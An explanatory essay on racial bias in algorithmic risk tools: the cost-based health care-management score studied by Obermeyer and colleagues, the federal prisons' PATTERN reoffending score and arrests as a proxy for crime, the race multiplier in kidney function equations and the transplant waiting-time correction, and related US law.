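Testing several possible labels for bias doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that could identify the least biased of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions using 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available records. Someone still has to think of the alternative labels and collect the data for them.

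### What doctors did with the score

Doctors could have corrected the score, since they knew their patients and the hospital asked for their opinion. To see whether they had, Obermeyer and colleagues compared actual enrolment with other ways of filling the same number of places:

| How patients are chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
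| At random within each score band | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health within each score band | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The group actually enrolled was 19.2 per cent Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3 per cent Black, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even that may overstate the doctors' effect. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than randomly chosen patients with similar scores would have been, though choosing by predicted health within the same score bands would have nearly doubled their share of the chronic conditions.

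The doctors did poorly, but they did not fully control enrolment, which also depended on where a patient's doctor practised, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and how long they had kept their insurance. All the doctors had also seen the hospital's information before deciding. The comparison is good evidence against relying on doctors to repair a biased score, but it does not show whom they would have chosen without one.

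### The manufacturer's response

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated their tests on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores.

The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. This lowered the excess to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. The researchers continued to work with the company without pay to try to put a better label into a later version. The 84 per cent figure comes from a test and does not measure what happened to patients after a new product went on sale.

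Eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American.

### The regulators' response

New York regulators identified the product, which the study had not named, as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro software. On 25 October 2019, the state's health commissioner and the head of its Department of Financial Services told the company in a letter to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. They wrote that the results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. That December, two US senators asked federal agencies and five large health companies what they were doing about biased algorithms, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden,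 Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

A federal rule followed in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the text. Hospitals and insurers covered by the rule must not discriminate through patient care decision support tools, and must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The Department of Health and Human Services judges those efforts case by case, and its suggested steps include asking vendors which inputs their tools use.

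A hospital following this advice would have flagged the 2019 score because it used age and sex, but the list of inputs would not have revealed the racial bias that came from the label. Obermeyer and colleagues later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises people to examine what a model predicts before the variables it uses. They had found that a badly chosen target was by far the more common of two kinds of bias, according to a passage that the economist Charles Manski quotes in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021).

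Hospitals had to comply with the rule by May 2025, but by then the American College of Radiology was warning that political changes and a reorganisation at HHS had made enforcement uncertain. A court later struck out the gender-identity provisions of the wider 2024 regulation. The rest of the regulation remains in force, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register.

The following month, HHS ended liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act for disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral in wording. It will now treat a statistical disparity only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. That makes Title VI of little use against a score like this one, whose bias Obermeyer and colleagues considered inadvertent. LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people, points out that the change applies only to Title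 VI. The change therefore does not repeal the rule on decision tools.

### Are cost-based scores still in use?

There seems to be no public count of how many health systems used cost-based scores in 2025 or 2026. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that builders often design care-management tools to predict future spending. In November 2026, Modenesi and colleagues wrote that health systems still used commercial algorithms to choose patients for these programmes, but the only figure they gave was the 2019 estimate of 200 million people. Some tools probably still predict cost, because insurers already hold the data and often want to control spending. But the 2019 figure doesn't measure current use, and some of the tools it covered may no longer have the same fault.

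### Neither cost nor illness measures benefit

Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a programme's limited places should go to the people it would help most, who may be neither the most expensive patients nor the sickest. Estimating how much each patient would gain is difficult, so health systems assume that those with the greatest needs will benefit most and try to predict need instead.

The sickest patients may not be the ones a programme helps most. Suppose 100 very sick patients average two emergency admissions a year each, and the programme can prevent 5 per cent of those admissions. Enrolling them avoids 10 admissions a year. Another 100 patients are less ill and average one admission every two years, but their problems respond well to a nurse's help. The programme can prevent 40 per cent of their admissions, or 20 a year. A score trained on cost or on chronic conditions would still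 rank the first group higher.

Starr made the same objection to sentencing scores, which estimate how likely a person is to reoffend but not how much a longer sentence would change that likelihood. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) also lists intervention effects and label quality as separate problems in decision-support models. Obermeyer and colleagues dealt only with label quality. They showed that the score was a biased measure of need and that a better measure would select more Black patients, but not that the newly selected patients would gain more from the programme than the people they replaced.

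The objection does not justify using cost as the label, though. According to the researchers, care-management programmes do not lower spending overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Many of the sicker Black patients had uncontrolled blood pressure or diabetes, which regular contact with a nurse could plausibly improve, so it is reasonable to think that many of them would have benefited. A hospital could test this by allocating places by lottery among patients with similar scores, then comparing the health of those who got a place with those who did not.

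### Training on patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

In 2021, Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and colleagues trained an algorithm on a different label to study why Black patients report more knee pain than others. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical discussion of the study, calls it novel because the researchers built their algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity.

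Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients often have worse pain than others with the same grade. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse. Another is that the damage is visible in the X-ray but the scale does not measure it. Which explanation is correct matters for treatment, because surgery can repair a knee but cannot relieve stress.

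Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported, using 25,049 X-ray records from 2,877 people, and tested it on 1,295 others. A model trained to copy radiologists' grades would have missed whatever the grading scale missed. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among people with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among people with the same predicted pain, so the grade accounted for 9 per cent of the gap and the algorithm's predictions for 43 per cent.

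The network predicted pain better than the standard grade even among patients of the same race, so its results cannot be fully explained by it recognising race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. Networks trained without any Black patients explained much less of the gap than networks trained on equally large mixed groups. But Ceccon and colleagues had found that removing a disadvantaged group made little difference in most of their data sets, so the importance of diverse data varies with the task.

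The algorithm left more than half of the racial gap unexplained, and it accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 per cent for the standard grade. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee it was using. They estimated that using the algorithm's predictions instead of the standard grade would double the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery, from 11 to 22 per cent. But they had no data on how surgeons made their decisions, or on whether patients would do better if surgeons used the algorithm.

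## Arrest as the measure of reoffending: the PATTERN tool in US federal prisons

Medical records exposed the hospital score's bias, but prison systems have no comparable record of actual offending, so developers of reoffending scores usually predict arrests instead. Since January 2020, the Federal Bureau of Prisons has predicted arrests with PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), a score that affects how early a prisoner can leave. PATTERN's point values are public, unlike those of COMPAS, and Congress ordered the Justice Department to test the tool every year and publish the results.

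### How PATTERN turns a file into a risk level

The First Step Act of 2018 required a risk assessment for federal prisoners, and consultants to the Justice Department's research agency built it. The current version, adopted in 2022, has separate scores for any reoffending and for violent reoffending, with different versions of each for men and women. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) lists the 15 inputs and their points. Youth and criminal history add the most points. A man can get up to 109 points on the score for any reoffending, including 35 for being under 26 and 40 for the longest criminal record. Violence, escapes and misconduct in prison add fewer points. A diploma, drug treatment and completed courses take points off.

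PATTERN classifies men with up to 5 points as minimum risk, 6 to 39 as low, 40 to 54 as medium, and above 54 as high. For example, a 24-year-old man might have a diploma, no drug problem, no record of violence or misconduct, and five of the criminal history points that federal courts count at sentencing. He would score 35 + 16 − 2 − 6 = 43, which is medium risk. Completing two courses would take off six points and make him low risk. A 45-year-old who is otherwise identical would score 22 and be low risk without taking any courses.

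For the general score, reoffending means any new arrest within three years of release, or any return to federal custody. Someone a court sends back for breaking the terms of release can therefore count as a reoffender without having committed a new crime. The only traffic arrests that count are those for drunk driving. The violent score uses only arrests for violence, but the Bureau's definition of violence includes weapons offences.

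### What a low level is worth

Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk on both scores over two assessments, a difference of about 60 days a year. The credits can move a prisoner to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release sooner. The Act describes them as a reward for taking part in programmes, but *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, found that prisoners could earn them without attending any.

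A medium or high level has a more serious consequence, because the prisoner must petition the warden before the credits can count. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia, a prisoner said his general score had fallen from 68 to 55 in a year, one point too high for medium. He calculated that taking every available programme would only bring him down to medium, and concluded that he would not get to use his credits. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026) confirms that only certain programmes can lower a score, and that no programme changes a prisoner's criminal history.

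### What the yearly tests found

The August 2024 test covered 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. PATTERN was not yet in use, so the researchers later calculated their scores from their files. In 78 per cent of random pairings of a man who reoffended (by the label's definition) with one who did not, the man who reoffended had the higher general score. Among men rated minimum risk, 10 per cent were arrested again or returned to prison within three years, compared with 31 per cent at low risk, 59 per cent at medium and 78 per cent at high.

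The results by race were less reassuring. The error rates below treat medium and high levels as predictions of reoffending, and the third column compares men who had the same score:

| Men, general score | New arrest or return | Rate compared with white men | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | – | 19% | 37% | 72% |
| Black | 50% | 6.6 points lower | 41% | 23% | 66% |
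| Hispanic | 42% | 4.3 points lower | 23% | 39% | 66% |
| Native American | 72% | 12.5 points higher | 41% | 25% | 83% |
| Asian | 28% | 9.3 points lower | 12% | 37% | 67% |

PATTERN therefore over-predicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian men relative to white men, and under-predicted it for Native American men. The errors for women were similar, with an over-prediction of 7.9 percentage points for Black women. The violent score under-predicted violent reoffending by Black men, whose rate of new violent arrests was 4.9 percentage points higher than that of white men with the same score.

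Northpointe could defend COMPAS by pointing out that a high score was at least as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones. PATTERN's general score fails both that test and ProPublica's. The National Institute of Justice is right that no score can satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ, but the base rates explain only a small part of the gap in false positive rates. By Chouldechova's formula, if Black men had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as white men, their false positive rate would have been 25 per cent, not 41. Rating Black men somewhat lower would have narrowed the gaps in all three measures.

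Changing the general score would not have led to early release for many more people, because only 7 per cent of men had a violent score low enough for the extra credits but a general score that was too high.

The previous test, published in March 2023, found a smaller over-prediction for Black women (6.9 points) and a larger one for Hispanic men (about 6 points). A summary by the Office of Justice Programs of the December 2021 test reports accuracy of 75 to 79 per cent on the same random-pair measure, similar to the later figures. That test also found the racial gaps in the data for the earlier version, so the 2022 redesign did not cause them. The first test, in January 2021, found mistakes in how the builders scored and coded the inputs, so they rebuilt the tool. According to the National Institute of Justice, the department also removed two inputs before PATTERN came into use because it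 believed they worsened racial disparities, and it later moved the thresholds, which reduced the racial difference in risk levels.

In January 2026 GAO still named the August 2024 test as the most recent. All the tests up to then covered people released before PATTERN could affect them, so none could show whether having or lacking the credits changed what prisoners did later.

### When arrests are the yardstick

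Uneven policing can distort the yearly tests as well as the score, because the tests compare predicted arrests with recorded arrests. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each leave prison, and 300 in each group reoffend. Police arrest 40 per cent of the reoffenders in the first group (120 people) and 60 per cent in the second (180). The recorded reoffending rates are 12 and 18 per cent, so a score calibrated to arrests makes the second group appear 1.5 times as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

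Suppose another score gives everyone a risk of 15 per cent, correctly treating the groups alike. On a test like the Justice Department's, it would appear to over-predict the first group's risk by 3 points and under-predict the second's by 3. A builder who corrected this apparent fault would add police bias to a score that had none.

It is therefore hard to tell from the 6.6-point figure for Black men how much PATTERN overestimates their offending. The overestimate is larger than 6.6 points if police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a white man for the same conduct, and smaller or nonexistent if they are less likely to. The figure for Native American men could likewise reflect more reoffending or closer policing.

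### How closely arrests follow crime

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each of whom was Black or white. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders more often for robbery and assault. These findings do not fit the simple account that police arrest Black offenders more readily for violence.

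Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened, since police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in fewer cases. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into investigating less serious violence when the victims are Black, or that Black residents with long experience of over-policing may be less willing to help the police. Either would mean that a low arrest rate for Black offenders is a sign of unequal treatment of the victims.

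These data leave out crimes that nobody reported, and the 16 states include none of the four most populous. The estimated effect of the offender's race also changed direction depending on which crimes the researchers analysed. But their findings agree with older surveys of crime victims, in which the racial mix of violent offenders roughly matched that of people arrested. Arrests for violence probably do not exaggerate Black offending much, if at all. They can still badly understate the risk from some offenders, such as those who commit sex crimes, because so few of those crimes end in arrest.

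Drug and traffic offences are different, because police find most of them by looking. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Because police concentrated on certain areas, they arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did so. In another study they cite, researchers measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even where drivers sped equally often. Researchers have therefore found an independent measure for some offences, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* goes too far when it says that reliable figures exist only on who gets arrested.

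On this evidence, PATTERN's violent label should be less prone to bias than its general one, which counts all arrests, including those for drugs. That conclusion is weaker because the violent label includes weapons offences, which Fogliato and colleagues did not study. Police often find illegal guns by stopping and searching people, so weapons arrests may depend on where they search.

The Justice Department hopes to replace arrests with convictions as PATTERN's measure of reoffending. The Bureau began working on this with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, but in 2026 GAO reported that it was too early to tell whether the data would be usable. Using convictions would exclude arrests that prosecutors dropped or courts rejected, but it would still miss offenders whom police never caught, and it would bring in prosecutors' decisions about whom to charge. In *Contagious Discrimination*,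 Lu and Mungan (2026) offer a theory of how biased policing, charging and sentencing can interact even when courtroom rules ignore race. All three can affect PATTERN scores because the tool's criminal history points come from earlier sentences.

### How a useful input can make a score worse

A builder might hope to correct for uneven policing by telling the model where each person lives. As mentioned earlier, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that this can backfire, and invented numbers make the reason easier to see. Two people each have three past arrests, but one lives where police make an arrest for 60 per cent of offences and the other where they do so for 30 per cent. People in both places commit eight offences on average. Past conduct is an imperfect guide, so suppose that each person's later offending falls halfway between their own past level and that average:

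| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Past offences | 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 | 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 |
| Expected later offences | (5 + 8) ÷ 2 = 6.5 | (10 + 8) ÷ 2 = 9 |
| Expected later arrests | 6.5 × 0.6 = 3.9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. Adding the neighbourhood improves its predictions of arrest, but also makes it rank the person who will commit fewer offences as the greater risk.

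The researchers first tested this on simulated people whose true offending they knew. Adding the neighbourhood improved predictions of arrest whatever effect on behaviour they assumed it had, but worsened predictions of offending when that effect was weak. They then used the 25,918 felony arrests described earlier to train two models to predict real later arrests. One used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest had happened in a police district with disproportionately many arrests. The researchers tested both models against simulated offending, under a range of assumptions about how much the neighbourhood mattered, and found the same pattern.

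Including neighbourhood can improve predictions of offending where it strongly affects how much crime people commit. More inputs also generally help if arrests differ from offending only by random error, so the result is not a general argument for leaving inputs out.

PATTERN does not use neighbourhood, so it avoids this mistake, but the table shows that leaving neighbourhood out achieves little. The two people then get equal scores, although one will commit 6.5 offences and the other 9, because the arrest record that both models use already reflects the policing.

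### Is prediction itself the problem?

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that critics of risk scores wrongly blame the scores for a problem with prediction itself. Every forecast of crime, whether by a formula or a judge, assumes that the future will resemble the past. If arrests or crimes have been more common in one racial group, an accurate forecast of them will rate that group as riskier. Dropping inputs linked to race, adjusting the results until the groups match, or returning to human judgment would at best hide this inequality and might make it worse. A judge who reads a defendant's criminal record relies on the same unequal past, but less visibly.

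Mayson is right about judges, and her argument explains why removing two inputs did not make PATTERN neutral, but it explains PATTERN's errors less well. In the 2024 test, 27 per cent of Black women had a new arrest or return, compared with 34 per cent of white women. A tool that projected the recorded past would have given Black women lower scores, but their average general score was 20.5, slightly above white women's 20.3. The same over-prediction appeared in the data the consultants used to build the tool, so later changes in policing are not its only cause. This inequality came from the way the points add up, and a better set of points could reduce it.

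*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that models can also increase the bias in their data. Even a modest increase matters for Mayson's argument, because two forecasts based on the same past data can then be unequal to different degrees.

Her own proposals allow for that. She wants the law to state more precisely which risks matter, and to stop using a risk to justify coercion if nobody can measure it without racial distortion. For PATTERN, this would favour the violent score over the general one, preferably with weapons arrests excluded. The groups' scores would still differ, because Black men in the 2024 test also had more arrests for violence than white men (25 per cent against 13). Research on violent crime gives little reason to think that police bias accounts for most of that difference.

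Mayson also argues that the state should, where it can, respond to high risk with support instead of restraint. The First Step Act does some of both. Federal Bureau of Prisons policy tells staff to take a medium or high risk level into account when they allocate programme places, but the extra credits go to prisoners at low risk. Places are also scarce. GAO found that 23 per cent of prisoners completed no programme or activity from 2022 to 2024. Of the 16 prisoners whose files it reviewed, ten had been on a waiting list for more than two years.

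## The kidney function equation and the transplant waiting list

COMPAS, PATTERN and the care-management score all left race out of their inputs. For more than 20 years, however, American laboratories included race in their estimates of how well a patient's kidneys worked. Their equations raised the result by about 16 to 21 per cent if the patient was Black, which made some Black patients look too healthy to start waiting for a transplant. Kidney specialists removed race from the standard equation in 2021, and the transplant system has since credited more than 21,000 people with waiting time they had lost. In some other medical formulas, though, removing race could leave Black patients worse off.

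### From a blood test to a place in the queue

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. It is around 100 in a healthy young adult, and a rate below 15 counts as kidney failure. Doctors can measure it by injecting a tracer and timing how fast it leaves the blood, but this takes hours, so they usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. The estimated GFR (eGFR) describes a patient's present condition and is not strictly a risk score, but the transplant system applies a threshold to it, as other systems do with risk scores.

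Creatinine also depends on how much muscle a person has and what they eat, so two people with equally good kidneys can have different levels. The equations adjust for age and sex partly for this reason. In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI published an equation that, for a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, was:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

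An equation from 1999 used a multiplier of about 1.21. A kidney specialist told HCPLive, a medical news site, that laboratories typically printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

A 45-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.8 would get these estimates:

| Equation | eGFR | 20 or below? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, man who is not Black | 18.0 | Yes |
| 2009, Black man | 20.9 | No |
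| 2021, any man | 19.1 | Yes |

The third column matters because a candidate's GFR can determine when waiting time starts, and candidates who have waited longer get higher priority. Under the rules of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US waiting list, an adult's waiting time starts on the earliest of three dates listed by Howell (2023) in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*: the day he registers with a GFR of 20 or less, the day his GFR falls to that level after he registers, or the day he starts regular dialysis.

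With the 2009 multiplier, a Black patient's estimate reached 20 only when the unadjusted figure had fallen to 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159). A patient whose kidney function was declining by 2 points a year lost about 16 months of waiting time. Dialysis limited the loss, because waiting time began when a patient started dialysis, whatever the estimate. The multiplier therefore did the most harm to patients whose kidneys were failing slowly, some of whom might have had a transplant without ever needing dialysis.

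### Why the equations included race

The 1999 equation was fitted to a sound measure of what it was meant to predict, unlike scores fitted to arrests or medical bills. Researchers had measured the glomerular filtration rate (GFR) of 1,628 people with kidney disease, fewer than 200 of whom were Black. On average, the Black patients had a higher measured GFR than other patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level, so the regression gave race its own coefficient.

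Studies from the 1990s attributed Black participants' higher creatinine to greater muscle mass. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls this explanation a misconception and a stereotype. A regression can show that race helps predict GFR from creatinine, but not whether the reason is muscle, diet, medicines or something peculiar to the people who joined the study. Even if the average difference was real, the multiplier raised the estimate by the same proportion for a frail Black woman as for a Black weightlifter. It also required patients with one Black parent to be classified as either Black or not Black.

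### How race came out of the equation

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, August 2020) surveyed clinical tools that adjusted for race, in fields from heart surgery to obstetrics. One heart-failure score added three points for any patient who was not Black, which made Black patients seem at lower risk. A calculator for women considering a vaginal birth after a caesarean predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women. Vyas later told a National Academies workshop that her interest began at medical school, where lecturers taught that race was not a reliable proxy for genetic difference while the clinics used race-adjusted tools every day.

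The article proposed asking whether the evidence for an adjustment is robust, whether a plausible mechanism explains it, and whether using it would reduce or worsen inequality. The kidney multiplier had some statistical support, but its mechanism was doubtful and its effect on the waiting list was harmful.

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020, which in 2021 recommended a new CKD-EPI equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. OPTN banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. Adoption elsewhere has been slower, and *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, October 2026) still described it as uneven across health systems.

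The waiting list changed little in the first year of the ban. Howell found that Black patients' share of new registrations rose from 29.4 to 30.1 per cent, and their share of transplants from 28.5 to 29.5 per cent. Among Black patients who received a kidney, the share who received it before starting dialysis rose from 11.7 to 13.9 per cent. Fewer Black candidates died while waiting, but deaths also fell in every other group.

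### Giving back the lost time

Because a ban could not help people who had already lost months or years of waiting time, OPTN's board unanimously approved a correction in December 2022, which took effect on 5 January 2023. Every kidney transplant programme had a year to search its list for Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed, and to ask OPTN to backdate their waiting time. Programmes must still check each new candidate, and only people registered as Black or African American are eligible (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

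OPTN completed 6,103 corrections in the first six months. The median gain was 1.7 years of waiting time, a quarter of the candidates gained more than 2.8 years, and one gained 16.4 years. By June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had gained waiting time and the median was still 1.7 years, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors.

The correction missed many people because it depended on old blood tests. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. By April 2024, 109 had gained waiting time, but 104 had not because the centre lacked the necessary laboratory records. The other 61 had died, left the list or already received a transplant. Patients who had seen doctors regularly before their kidneys failed were the most likely to have the right test on file. Rohan Khazanchi, who led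 the main national study of the policy, noted that people who become very ill quickly may have no earlier test that proves a delay.

In June 2025 an OPTN committee asked the board to require programmes to write down where they would look for such records. The committee also wanted programmes to tell every candidate whether they had found any, and whether they had applied for extra time.

### What happened to transplant rates

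Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the correction (HealthDay, 2026). About 56,000 of the candidates were Black, and 27 per cent of Black patients had their waiting time changed. The correction was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. According to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, rates rose for Black patients whether they joined the list before or after starting dialysis.

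Candidates of other races did not become less likely to get a transplant. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) reports that doctors writing in an accompanying editorial took this as evidence against "zero-sum concerns". That conclusion is too strong, because moving one candidate up a list ranked partly by waiting time moves someone else down, and Khazanchi cautioned that the supply of kidneys had grown in the same years. With a fixed supply, other candidates would probably have received fewer transplants. That would not have made the correction unfair, since they had been ahead partly because of the multiplier.

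After this increase, transplant rates flattened or began to fall, HCPLive reported in 2026. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, a patients' charity, explained that the policy had finished making up for a past harm. We would expect this from a one-off correction, because the candidates it moves up get their kidneys sooner and there is no further gain after that. The policy also did nothing for people who never reached the list, which Garimella considers the bigger remaining problem.

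### What the new equation gets wrong

Removing race did not remove the difference that the multiplier was meant to capture. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, compared estimates with directly measured GFR. These were the median errors:

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
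| 2009, with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation was wrong by 3.2 points more for Black patients than for others. With the new one, the two groups' errors are 7.5 points apart. The same eGFR therefore now means different things for a Black patient and a white patient, and by the standard of calibration the new equation is worse. (These figures cover patients with all levels of kidney function, and the errors should be smaller near the cutoff of 20.)

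For a Black patient hoping for a transplant, an estimate that is slightly too low is better than one that is slightly too high, because the patient starts accruing waiting time earlier. For white patients, the new equation can delay that start by raising their estimates. In the example above, it raised a white man's estimate from 18.0 to 19.1. The same proportional increase would move another white man from 19.5 to 20.6, above the cutoff.

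Doctors also use eGFR to diagnose kidney disease and to choose drugs, where an error in either direction can do harm. A 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 2.5 had an eGFR of 31.2 under the old equation and has 28.7 under the new one. Under its US label, metformin, a common diabetes drug, should not be used below 30. The new equation therefore makes him ineligible for the drug, which protects him if his true rate is 28 but needlessly deprives him of a useful treatment if it is 31. Lower estimates will lead doctors to diagnose kidney disease in more Black patients, including some who do not have it, while higher estimates will delay diagnosis for some other patients.

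A second blood test, for cystatin C, reduces the conflict. This protein depends less on muscle than creatinine does, and Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation using both substances was more accurate than creatinine alone and left a smaller difference between the groups. The task force recommended wider use of the test. For a patient near a cutoff or starting a risky drug, using the test is better than arguing over which multiplier to use.

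### When an adjustment for race helps

Vyas and colleagues worried mainly about race adjustments that steer care away from Black patients, but others can steer care towards them. Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson (2024) studied one in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*. They used records of 77,836 adults in the Southern Community Cohort Study to predict who would develop colorectal cancer. A family history of cancer is an important input, but it predicted the disease less well for Black participants, whose family histories are less reliably recorded.

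A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead a model. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people in each group have a parent who had the cancer. These people have a 10 per cent risk of developing it themselves, and everyone else has a 4 per cent risk. The white patients all know their family history, but half of the Black patients with an affected parent unknowingly answer no. Of the 900 Black patients who answer no, 100 have a 10 per cent risk and 800 have a 4 per cent risk, for an average of 4.7 per cent. White patients who answer no have a 4 per cent risk. A model that ignores race has to give everyone who answers no the same figure, which will be lower than the Black patients' average risk.

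In the real data, a model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved its predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening. Recording family histories properly would be a better remedy, but a hospital cannot do that retroactively for patients it has to assess today.

Critics of race adjustment, such as the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), reply that individual care should rely on the most relevant factors, not on broad racial categories. This argument is convincing where data on those factors are available. Undark's opinion article *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) reports that the PREVENT equations for heart disease leave out race but add kidney health, diabetes and the patient's zip code, and that their builders had data on 6 million patients. The argument is weaker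 for a clinic that has only a short questionnaire with unreliable answers.

The gain from including race may also be modest. Gotkine (2024), in *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions*, reported that Madison Coots and colleagues found a smaller clinical benefit than expected from including race in predictions of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. One reason to expect this is that a small change in estimated risk alters treatment only for patients near the threshold, for whom the benefits and harms of treatment are nearly equal. This argument does not apply to the transplant list, where the cutoff is an administrative rule and a patient on the wrong side of it could lose a year or more of priority.

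The case for removing race is therefore strongest where the adjustment keeps sick people from care, as the kidney multiplier did, or where a better measurement can replace it. Keeping race is easiest to justify where the other inputs are less reliable for one group and leaving race out would hide that group's illness. Medicine as a whole is moving towards removal. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reported that a growing number of specialties had given up race-based tools. According to Oza, dozens remain.

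### What US law requires

Since May 2025, the 2024 rule on decision tools under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has required hospitals to look for tools that use race as an input. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that such a tool leads to discrimination, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). The rule covers paper tools as well as software, including flowcharts for sorting patients by urgency, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. The old kidney equation is the kind of tool this search would find. A hospital could still defend an adjustment like the one for colorectal cancer, because the rule requires hospitals to reduce the risk of discrimination, not to remove race from their formulas.

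HHS has promised to keep enforcing the rule's protections against race discrimination, but it has narrowed what it will treat as race discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed liability for disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS did the same in July 2026, arguing that the old provisions went beyond the statute and pushed hospitals and others towards "racial balancing" to avoid investigation. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP) had objected to the Justice Department's rule, arguing that harmful effects in health care would become harder to identify and remedy if people had to prove intent.

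The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals may not sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Patients had therefore depended on federal agencies to act, and LeadingAge concludes that they now effectively have no recourse under that law. Although HHS did not repeal the rule on decision tools, the change may weaken it too, because Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination and much of its enforcement procedure from Title VI.

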